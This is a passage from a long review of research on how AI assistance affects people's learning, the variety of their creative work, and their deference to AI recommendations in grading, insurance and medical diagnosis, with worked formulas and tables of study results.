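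The third experiment used reading-comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, the American college admissions test. After five questions with or without AI, the 168 people left in the sample answered three more alone. The AI group got 76% of these right, compared with 89% for the other group, and skipped 8%, compared with 1%. Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. Both differences are statistically significant. Five questions are too few to teach people much about reading, so the gap in correct answers probably reflects effort more than skill. Skipping can explain at most about half of that gap, but people who didn't skip may still have read less carefully.

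The reason effort falls is less clear. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, so that ordinary work starts to feel slow. People on a flat fee may also resent losing a useful tool halfway through. The control group in the reading experiment lost only a sidebar of test-taking tips, which is a smaller loss. The Turkish pupils had grades at stake and still did worse, so resentment is unlikely to be the full explanation.

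A further weakness of online experiments is that participants may use AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the no-AI group used it, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. They then moved to another platform where they could check screen recordings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use outside help. Control participants who ignored this request during the test would have widened the gap between the groups, while participants from the AI group who ignored it would have narrowed the gap.

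### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

People used the AI in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the developers who had the chatbot into six patterns of use.

| What the developer did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the AI's code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
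| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Started with questions and ended by handing over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had the AI find faults or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as developers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. The slowest group learned least, so time spent on a task is a poor sign of learning. Developers in that group took longer than those working without AI, but they relied on the chatbot to diagnose each fault.

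Liu and colleagues found a similar split in their second experiment, with the harm concentrated among people who wanted answers. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

The answer-seekers might have done poorly even if they had asked for hints instead. In the same experiment, the 12% of people who had the AI but never used it solved 89% of the final problems, well above the control group. Since they didn't use the AI, they were presumably more able or more motivated from the start, even though a short pretest with easy problems had shown no significant difference between the groups. Lower initial ability or motivation could likewise explain part of the answer-seekers' poor result. Anthropic also makes no causal claim for the six patterns,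 some of which describe only two or three people.

In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (2026), Wu, Yao and colleagues had 132 people use logical clues to put six objects in order. They compared AI users with non-users who had started out about equally fast and accurate. Heavy users, who asked for help on more than 40% of the problems, later placed an average of 4.2 objects correctly without AI, against 5.0 for the matched non-users, and took about 50% longer. Light users did about as well as their matches. The groups may still have differed in motivation, so the gap between heavy users and non-users may not be due entirely to AI use.

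Wu and colleagues randomised how much each request for help revealed, and their results complicate the advice to give learners small hints. People who could see the positions of three objects did better while they had help and, on average, no worse afterwards. People who could see only one position did no better with help and seemed to do worse later, although the evidence for that drop is weak (p = 0.08). A single position may interrupt someone's reasoning without showing them how the task works. But the larger hint widened the gap between people who had started strong and people who had started weak.

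### Novices who kept what they gained

Some evidence suggests that AI can instead help learners. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer phased in an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. New agents who had it from the start reached 2.5 resolutions an hour within two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months.

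Those figures measure assisted performance, so we can't tell from them whether anyone learned. The assistant sometimes crashed, for between a few minutes and a few hours. During these outages, agents who had been using it still finished their chats about 15 to 25% faster than before they had it. The advantage was small after one month of exposure and clear after three. If the agents had only been relying on the assistant, they should have slowed to their old speed or below it.

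More surprisingly, the agents who had followed the most suggestions in their first month stayed fast in an outage, while those who had mostly ignored the assistant showed no improvement. In Liu's experiments, by contrast, copying was associated with less learning. One likely reason for the difference is that an agent who sends a suggested reply immediately sees how a customer with a real problem responds. The suggestions were also worth copying, because the assistant had learned from the conversations of the company's most successful agents.

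The outage result is limited because outages were rare, the estimates are noisy, and the chats that came in during a crash may have been unusual. For individual chats, the researchers could measure only duration, and a short chat doesn't always mean the problem was solved. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a randomised experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that the assistant raised customer ratings most for the weakest agents and lowered them for the strongest. The experiment did not study long-run learning, so it can't confirm that the gains last after agents stop using the assistant.

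Medicine has a hopeful result too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained in colonoscopy with AI and three who had trained without it, using each doctor's first 1,000 unaided examinations after training. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%, a difference of about five percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 7.6). The AI-trained doctors also seemed to take about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though the timing was missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suspect that frequent alerts had taught them to look more thoroughly. Trainees using the AI still have to steer the camera, and its marks show them growths they had overlooked.

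However, the confidence interval is far too narrow because it treats the 6,000 patients as the sample, when only six doctors were trained. Detection rates among trainees elsewhere have ranged from 14% to 36%. If the doctors' underlying rates vary with a standard deviation of five points, two groups of three will differ by this much about one time in five even if training with AI has no effect. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to their training. The Norwegian trial is another reason for caution, because its less experienced doctors showed no clear lasting gain in unaided detection after a period with AI.

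The strongest contrary evidence is a randomised trial reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). It gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some were allowed to use any AI tool, and about two thirds of them did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3% (p = 0.034). A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Supervisors were in the room, so most of the concern about secret AI use doesn't apply, although rule-breaking on the first test may explain a modest share of that day's gain.

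Students with access to the AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. The AI did some of the drafting for them, and the test didn't include any drafting.

### Chatbots and calculators

People who are relaxed about AI in education often cite classroom studies of calculators. Brookings (2016), an American research institute, counts more than 120 such studies, and three meta-analyses generally find that calculators do not damage paper-and-pencil skills.

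Brookings calls the support "qualified". In Hembree and Dessart's meta-analysis, average pupils did better with calculators in every grade except fourth, where pupils without calculators did slightly better. Children in that grade, aged about nine or ten, are still learning to do by hand what the calculator does for them. Ellington's later analysis had too little data to establish whether pupils retained their skills, and could not examine whether they applied them to new kinds of problem. The reassuring evidence is therefore mostly about what pupils could do soon after the lessons.

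A chatbot can displace more of a learner's thinking than a calculator does, because it can take over a whole word problem, including the decision about what to divide by what. It can also teach more, because it can explain how to solve the problem. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a trial with 274 people, ChatGPT-generated help for mathematics problems produced learning gains of 17%, against 2% for people who had no help. None of these experiments compares chatbots and calculators directly.

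Liu and colleagues add that some skills matter even when a machine performs them perfectly, because later skills depend on them. Few adults need to add fractions by hand, but a pupil who never learned how will struggle with algebra.

### Why the results split

The fourth-grade exception suggests that AI prevents learning when it performs the step the learner is there to practise, which would explain much of the conflict. The Turkish pupils' chatbot solved mathematics problems, which the pupils then had to do themselves in the exam. The American undergraduates mostly used AI to explain or draft, and their test measured what they had understood. Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. The average effect on learning was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, and the losses often came from settings where the AI could do the practice for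 the learner.

AEI's *AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier* describes a programming course in which an algorithm chose how hard each student's next practice problem should be, and the students had to solve it. They scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam than classmates who worked through a fixed sequence of problems.

This explanation was proposed after the results were known, so it needs its own test. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* does not support it, as it found no significant difference in effects by type of task, length of the intervention or version of the model. However, its task categories were broad, such as solving problems and acquiring knowledge, and did not distinguish studies by who did the practising.

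*Verified, not generated* (2026) instead proposes that AI helps weaker users when it carries reliable expertise, and does harm when users must judge for themselves what to accept. This fits the results for customer-support agents but fits Liu's experiments poorly. Reliable answers keep learners from picking up mistakes but don't make them think, and people in those experiments did worse afterwards even though the chatbot had the correct solution to every fraction problem.

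Feedback from outside the AI probably matters as well. Customers supplied it in the call centre, and senior colleagues supply it in many jobs, though AI may be reducing it. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws on interviews about how junior software developers learn. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something or which library to use, because AI had already answered those questions. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and the overall design of the software. Seniors may welcome the change, and the remaining conversations may be better, but a junior who asks less often gives her seniors fewer chances to spot a misunderstanding. Most interviewees thought that learning with AI tended to be shallower, but their view deserves some caution because the Turkish pupils judged their own progress so badly.

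The length of the studies may also explain part of the split. None of the three sets of trials that found harm followed learners beyond a school term. Liu's participants used AI for 10 to 15 minutes and took the test immediately. Shen and Tamkin's quiz came straight after a task of about half an hour, and each of the Turkish exams came at the end of the practice session. The call-centre and endoscopy studies followed people for months and found gains, but neither assigned the AI at random. Over months, a developer who let the chatbot write her first Trio program might learn the library on her second, or she might never look at the code again. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from coding agents than from the chatbot they tested, because someone using an agent can skip even the thinking that goes into writing a question.

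## What AI help does to originality and creative ability

Variety matters in creative work, whereas a whole class can give the same right answer to a fraction problem without any loss. If ten writers hand in the same good story, they have produced only one story. AI help can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike, and neither effect shows what people can create once they stop using AI. Studies therefore need to measure quality, variety and unaided ability separately.

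### Counting different ideas

Homogenisation is growing similarity among the works of different people who use the same AI. One measure is the effective number of ideas, 1/Σp², where p is the share of works that use each idea. The sum Σp² is the chance that two works drawn at random share an idea, if the same work can be drawn twice. Ten writers with ten different ideas give 1/(10 × 0.1²) = 10. If six of them take the same AI idea and four keep their own, the sum is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.4. The effective number falls to 2.5, even though five ideas remain, because six of the ten works use the same one.

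The effective number falls only if the six writers anchor on the AI's suggestion, meaning that they stay close to it, and all receive much the same suggestion. If the AI had given each of them a different idea, the effective number would still be 10, however closely they followed it.

Most studies measure how similar texts are instead of counting ideas, because counting would require someone to read every text and decide which idea it used. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. Researchers then compute the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. The method works on thousands of texts, but two stories can also score as similar because they share a setting or a format.

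### The first experiments with writers

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas. They rated stories by writers offered one AI idea 5.4% higher for novelty than stories by writers who worked alone, and stories by writers offered up to five ideas 8.1% higher.

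The stories also became more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average similarity between an unaided story and the rest of its group was about 90.0. It rose by 0.9 points with one AI idea and 0.7 with up to five. Doshi and Hauser's figure of 10.7% is the 0.9-point rise as a share of the 8.1-point range among unaided stories, not a 10.7% rise in similarity. The shift is roughly half a standard deviation, so readers of a few stories might well not notice it.

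Writers who used an AI idea anchored on it. Their stories were about 5% more similar to that idea than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen AI idea on the same topic.

*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) found that different people's lists of ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT 3.5 than when they used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with hints such as "Turn it upside down". Each person used both while listing as many ideas as they could, for example for making a stuffed toy more fun. An individual's own list was about as varied with ChatGPT as with the cards. If anchoring were the whole explanation, each person's own list should have narrowed too, so this suggests that the main cause was the shared source of ideas. The analysis covered only 33 people, though, so it could easily have missed some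 narrowing within each list.

### Whether newer models still give similar answers

Those experiments used models that are now old. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and sampled 50 answers per request from each model. For a typical model and request, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

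How alarming these scores are depends on the comparison. Two answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but they share neither a topic nor a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, instead compared answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The models' answers do cluster, but much of their high similarity comes from answering the same question.

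Schaeffer and colleagues also counted ideas directly. They asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time and got 750 answers, of which 80.5% included a river. Rivers appeared in 90.2% of answers from 43 of the models that Jiang and colleagues had tested. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the effective number of metaphors from the newer models as 6.2, using an entropy-based formula that gives rare ideas more weight. The same counts give about 3.6 with 1/Σp². Even 3.6 overstates the variety, because some answers listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river, which puts 1/Σp² below 1.4.

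People might often choose the river metaphor too, since it goes back at least to Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for comparison, but they suspected that AI had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett (2026) compared models with people on standard creativity tests in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. They tested 22 models and 102 people, according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* reports that answers from different commercial models were much more alike than people's answers. A group of writers would therefore regain little variety by each choosing a different chatbot.

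Answers from different models don't seem to be getting more varied with newer releases. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared models from different providers released at around the same time, measuring the distance between their answers as 1 minus cosine similarity. When the task was to list original uses for everyday objects, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each prompt only once. Patel and colleagues also embedded each list of uses as a single text, so newer models may have converged partly in how they lay out and phrase a list, and not only in the uses they suggest.

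Part of the clustering probably comes from how developers train chatbots. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Padmakumar and He in which people wrote argumentative essays with GPT-3. The essays became more alike when people used a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, but not when they used the base model.

### How large the effect is among people

Similar answers from models matter only to the extent that people adopt them. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people creating with AI and found a small homogenising effect, which did not seem to result from selective publication. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, reports an effect of 0.33 standard deviations. The effect was larger when the task restricted what people could write about than when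 they could choose almost freely.

The effect of AI help on originality probably also depends on how much of the work people hand over. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) cites an experiment by Chen and Chan on advertising copy. The similarity of the advertisements rose by 60% when people used AI as a ghostwriter and by 32% when they used it to review their own copy.

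Evidence from published research papers is less worrying. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14,262 papers from CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, going back to 1982. Vocabulary has recently become more varied, the opposite of what homogenisation would produce. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but this increase had disappeared by 2026. Words typical of AI, such as "delve", became more common around 2024 and then faded.

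These figures measure wording, and researchers could write about the same few ideas in very different words. The figures also don't separate authors who used AI from those who didn't. But they do suggest that some visible signs of AI writing are temporary, perhaps because authors learn to avoid them.

### What people can create once the AI is gone

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,100 people in total. Some people had help from GPT-4o for three rounds, then everyone played a video game for a minute and took a final test alone. In the first experiment, people listed creative uses for an object such as a tyre. The AI gave one group seven ready-made uses and another group seven strategies from a brainstorming method, while a control group got no help.

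In the final test, people who had seen ready-made uses did not differ significantly from the control group in originality or variety. Those who had seen strategies were less original (p = 0.009), and each person's ideas were more alike. Many people seem to have ignored the ready-made uses, which a computer model scored as about half a point more original, on a five-point scale, than the ideas that group wrote with the uses in front of them.

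In the second experiment, people looked for a word that links three others, as "book" links shelf, log and worm. The AI gave some people its answer and others related words to start from. Seeing the answer raised scores while the AI was helping, but not afterwards. People who had received related words scored 10.6 percentage points lower than the control group in the final test (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 18.6).

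This finding casts some doubt on the advice to ask AI for hints instead of answers. The people who did better with hints in the fractions experiment had chosen to ask for them, whereas Kumar and colleagues assigned hints at random and found harm. However, their participants had only a few minutes to practise an unfamiliar method and may still have been trying to apply it in the final test. If so, the harm would reflect interference from a half-learned method rather than a loss of creative ability.

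A longer experiment found similar results for ability but also raised a separate concern about variety. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 61 college students two creative tasks a day for a week. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on days 1 and 7, and about half had access to it on the days between. Raters scored the ChatGPT group's ideas higher while they had access, but the advantage had largely disappeared by day 7.

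Liu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that creativity returned to its baseline. In two of their 11 comparisons without ChatGPT, former users did better than the control group. Their solutions were more useful on day 7 (p = 0.02), and their ideas were more novel a month later (p = 0.04). Chance can easily produce one or two such results among 11. Either way, the data show no loss of creative ability compared with the control group.

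A month later, the former users' answers were still more alike than the control group's, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33, although the groups had started out almost equal. If the test treated every pair of answers as independent, the difference is less certain than its small p-value suggests, because each answer belongs to many pairs. The final task was part of a follow-up survey, and a few former users secretly using ChatGPT could have made their group's answers more similar. PsyPost reports that de Rooij and Biskjaer consider the evidence for lasting homogenisation preliminary.

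Brain recordings have added to the worry about lost ability. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 people wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided. Recordings of electrical activity through the scalp (EEG) showed weaker connectivity between brain areas in people who had more outside help. Chatbot users also felt the least ownership of their essays, and in the first session 83% of them could not accurately quote what they had just written. But a 2026 comment by Kohrs and colleagues documents problems in the study's analysis and reporting, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats the results as suggestive at most.

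Only a later test of unaided writing could show that anyone had lost the ability to write. Someone who composes fewer sentences has less to do and less to remember, so lower brain activity and trouble quoting the text are unsurprising during assisted work, however accurate the recordings. Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, present lasting creative atrophy as an untested hypothesis.

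### Better work without the sameness

The strongest point in AI's favour is how much it helps weaker writers. Before their experiment, Doshi and Hauser gave everyone a creativity test that asked for ten words as different from each other as possible. With access to five AI ideas, low scorers wrote stories that were 10.7% more novel and seemed up to 26.6% better written. That put them level with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing from AI. The high scorers asked for AI ideas just as often, so they may have given up some variety without getting better stories.

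A 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI teams by Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found larger gains when people created something than when they made a decision. Both results concern the quality of assisted work, which can improve for individuals even if the group's work becomes less varied.

Wan and Kalman tried to keep the benefits of AI help without making people's work more alike. They noticed that everyone in Doshi and Hauser's experiment had received ideas generated from near-identical prompts. So they had GPT-4o write 300 plots as ten invented characters with different backgrounds and tastes, including a comedy lover from the Caribbean. Plots by different characters had an average similarity of 82.9, compared with 91.0 for plots from a plain prompt like Doshi and Hauser's.

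Wan and Kalman then analysed 97 human stories. The average similarity to the rest of the group was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 for writers offered one plot and 90.2 for those offered up to five. They describe their experiment as underpowered, but the 95% confidence interval for the one-plot group runs from about 1.4 points less similar than the no-AI group to half a point more similar, so a rise as large as Doshi and Hauser's looks unlikely. The two experiments used different people and different models, so a firmer test would include a group that receives ordinary AI ideas. It would also check whether readers still prefer the assisted stories.

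Simpler changes to the prompt have had less effect, at least on models working alone. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other prompts for metaphors on their 15 models, including one that told the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea made up about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%. The effective number of ideas (by the entropy formula) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. They did not establish whether the new metaphors were good.

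Personalised models remain a theoretical remedy. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) work out what happens to writing style when many people keep using the same model. In their simplest case, a writer who prefers style r and uses a model with style q settles at (1 − λ)r + λq, where λ is the pressure to conform. If λ is the same for everyone, the difference between two writers shrinks to (1 − λ) times the difference between their preferred styles. With λ = 0.6, 40% of that difference remains.

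The model's style q cancels out of that difference. Retraining a shared model on its users' writing therefore changes the style they converge on but leaves their writing just as similar. If each writer's model learns from that writer's own text, q differs between writers and more of the variety can remain. The result concerns style, not ideas, and the paper tests it only in simulations.

Thejaswi and colleagues also explain that writers may not protect variety themselves, because each writer gains from clear, conventional prose while the loss of a distinctive voice falls partly on everyone else. How serious that loss is depends on the work. An insurer may want its assessors to send nearly identical rejection letters, since customers with similar claims should get similar explanations. A publisher looking for new stories has more to lose, and it can't recover the missing variety by choosing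 more carefully among the stories it receives.

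## How people defer to AI while still formally deciding

Many people who work with AI spend much of their time deciding whether to accept its output. A claims assessor, for example, can reject any of an AI system's recommendations, but that authority gives her no real influence if she would approve a wrong recommendation as readily as a right one.

People who formally make a decision may still defer to an AI system through automation bias, the habit of following the system. Automation bias can also make them overlook something because the system didn't flag it. Deferring gives good results whenever the system is right, so whether it does harm depends on how often the system is wrong and how many of its errors people would have caught by themselves.

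### One decision, step by step

A customer reports a burst pipe, and the system recommends paying. The assessor sees this recommendation when she opens the file, so she starts from "burst pipe" and looks for reasons to change her mind. The photographs show a wet ceiling, which fits. She doesn't go on to study the skirting board, where an old brown stain would point to a slow leak. If she does notice the stain, she can approve the claim anyway with one click, or she can reject the recommendation, which means writing a reason and keeping the customer waiting when she may turn out to be wrong.

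People can stay close to a suggested answer even when they have all they need to work out the right one. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark an exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist told them which of the pupil's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told a random subset of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest that an AI system had.

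A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair mark. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers ended up 1.39 points away on average if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI had, a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. The usual figure of 0.30 points, or 22%, comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers, such as subject and region. Most of the remaining error therefore appeared whether or not teachers thought an AI was involved. It isn't clear how much of it came from anchoring, because no group marked the exercise without seeing the 5 first.

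When the 5 was too generous, it made no clear difference whether the mark supposedly came from an AI or a colleague, though the estimate is imprecise. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The evidence for this explanation is only weak. Teachers rated the supposed AI grader as less able than the supposed colleague in both situations, and they gave these ratings after choosing their marks. Younger teachers and those confident with technology seemed to defer most to harsh AI marks, but Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the confidence intervals for some groups overlap.

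AI can narrow a person's search. In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time when they had the AI. They apparently took the lack of a prompt to mean there was nothing to find. The experiment was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening.

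How carefully people check AI output also seems to depend on how much they trust the tool. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues in which 319 knowledge workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confidence people had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. This is only a correlation in self-reported data, and it may partly reflect good sense, since some tasks, such as reformatting a list, need little critical thinking.

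Checking an AI's answer takes effort, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people tend to defer more when the answer is harder to verify. The law can also discourage disagreement, since, as Sánchez points out, a doctor may be liable for rejecting a right recommendation as well as for following a wrong one. Workload and targets usually push people towards approving what the AI recommends.

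Worse, people may be less likely to intervene when an error is large. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* summarises an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how well other people had done in a mathematics test. The students received estimates from a statistical model or from other people, and some could adjust them. Those who could were less likely to adjust estimates that were far off than estimates that were nearly right, and overall their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Even so, they were more confident in their predictions than students who could not adjust the estimates. The students had only short profiles to go on and no expertise in the task, so a trained reviewer might do better.

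### When a reviewer improves on the AI

Some simple algebra shows how good a reviewer has to be. Let a be the AI's accuracy, u the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides, and c the share of its errors that she corrects. The accuracy of the two together is:

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)c

The first part counts the correct answers she leaves alone, and the second counts the errors she puts right. The AI alone has accuracy a, so the reviewer improves on it only if:

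(1 − a)c > au

She must correct more errors than she introduces. Dividing by (1 − a) shows that the share of errors she corrects, c, must exceed au/(1 − a).

Suppose the claims system is right about 900 claims in 1,000 and the assessor wrongly overrides 45 of those, or 5%. She improves accuracy only if she corrects more than 45 of the system's 100 errors. If the system improves to 990 correct claims and she still overrides 5% of them, she introduces about 50 errors and has only 10 to correct. Even if she corrects all 10, the insurer's decisions would be more accurate without her.

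| The AI's accuracy | Errors she must correct if she wrongly overrides 5% of correct answers | If she wrongly overrides 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | More than 20% | More than 4% |
| 90% | More than 45% | More than 9% |
| 95% | More than 95% | More than 19% |
| 99% | Impossible | More than 99% |

As the AI improves, a reviewer can go from useful to harmful without getting worse at her job. To remain useful, she has to become more selective about when she overrides it. This is difficult because the rate at which she catches the AI's errors and the rate at which she rejects its correct answers tend to rise and fall together. If her manager tells her to challenge the system more often, both will probably rise.

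The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they seldom are. Wrongly refusing to pay for a family's ruined kitchen does more harm than wrongly paying for a carpet, so an assessor who prevents the first kind of error may be worth having even if she causes more of the second. The formula also uses an average over all cases. A system that is right 99% of the time may be right only 80% of the time when the photographs are blurred. An assessor who reviews only those claims needs to correct just over a fifth of the errors.

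### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. With each image, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave them a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

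| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall accuracy by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column takes the first figure as 1 − u and the second as c, with a at 70% because 28 of the 40 suggestions were right. Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the suggestions alone, and only by about one percentage point. The radiologists gave a wrong rating to nearly a fifth of the images that came with a correct suggestion, though people who cite this study mostly discuss the wrong suggestions. If 95% of the suggestions were right, the same behaviour would leave even the very experienced group at about 80% accuracy, although they might well trust a better system more.

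We can't tell how much of the drop of 37 to 60 points the wrong suggestions caused, because we don't know how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images without a suggestion, and those images may have been harder than the rest. As Sánchez notes, the AI was also simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the ratings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated experiment in which wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 health-care professionals below their baseline without AI.

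Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included this training. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on each.

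Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the damage without preventing it. The trial also had no group without AI, so it is impossible to say whether flawed advice was worse than none.

People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert. Together with the results from the Greek teachers, this suggests that much of what researchers call automation bias is ordinary deference to a second opinion. However, an AI can give the same bad advice to thousands of reviewers, while a mistaken colleague usually misleads only a few.

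### Good advice that people don't use

Deference is one problem, but doctors also fail to benefit from AI that is better than they are. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Other physicians, who did not know which group had produced each answer, scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

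The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was two points, with a confidence interval from four points worse to eight points better. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but the physicians clearly achieved little of the improvement possible with GPT-4.

Part of the reason may be how the physicians wrote their prompts. They had no special training in this, whereas the researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts. Other proposed explanations are that physicians stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial tested none of these.

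Later trials found larger benefits. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a version of GPT-4 designed to collaborate on diagnosis. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in which every physician had learned to use AI but only half could consult it.

| Participants | Without the model | With the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
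| 50 American physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 70 clinicians using the customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% if it answered first, 82% if second | 90% |
| 58 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan | 43% | 71% | About 83% |

The model did better alone than with a doctor in all three trials. Clinicians who saw its answer first scored three points higher than those who gave their own answer first, although a difference that small could easily be chance in a trial of this size. If the difference is real, anchoring may have helped because the model was right more often than the clinicians.

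The larger benefits are harder to interpret because doctors who learn to follow a good model will score closer to it but will also follow it more often when it is wrong. The two Pakistani trials are consistent with this. AI-trained physicians gained about 28 points from access to the model in one trial and lost 14 points to planted errors in the other.

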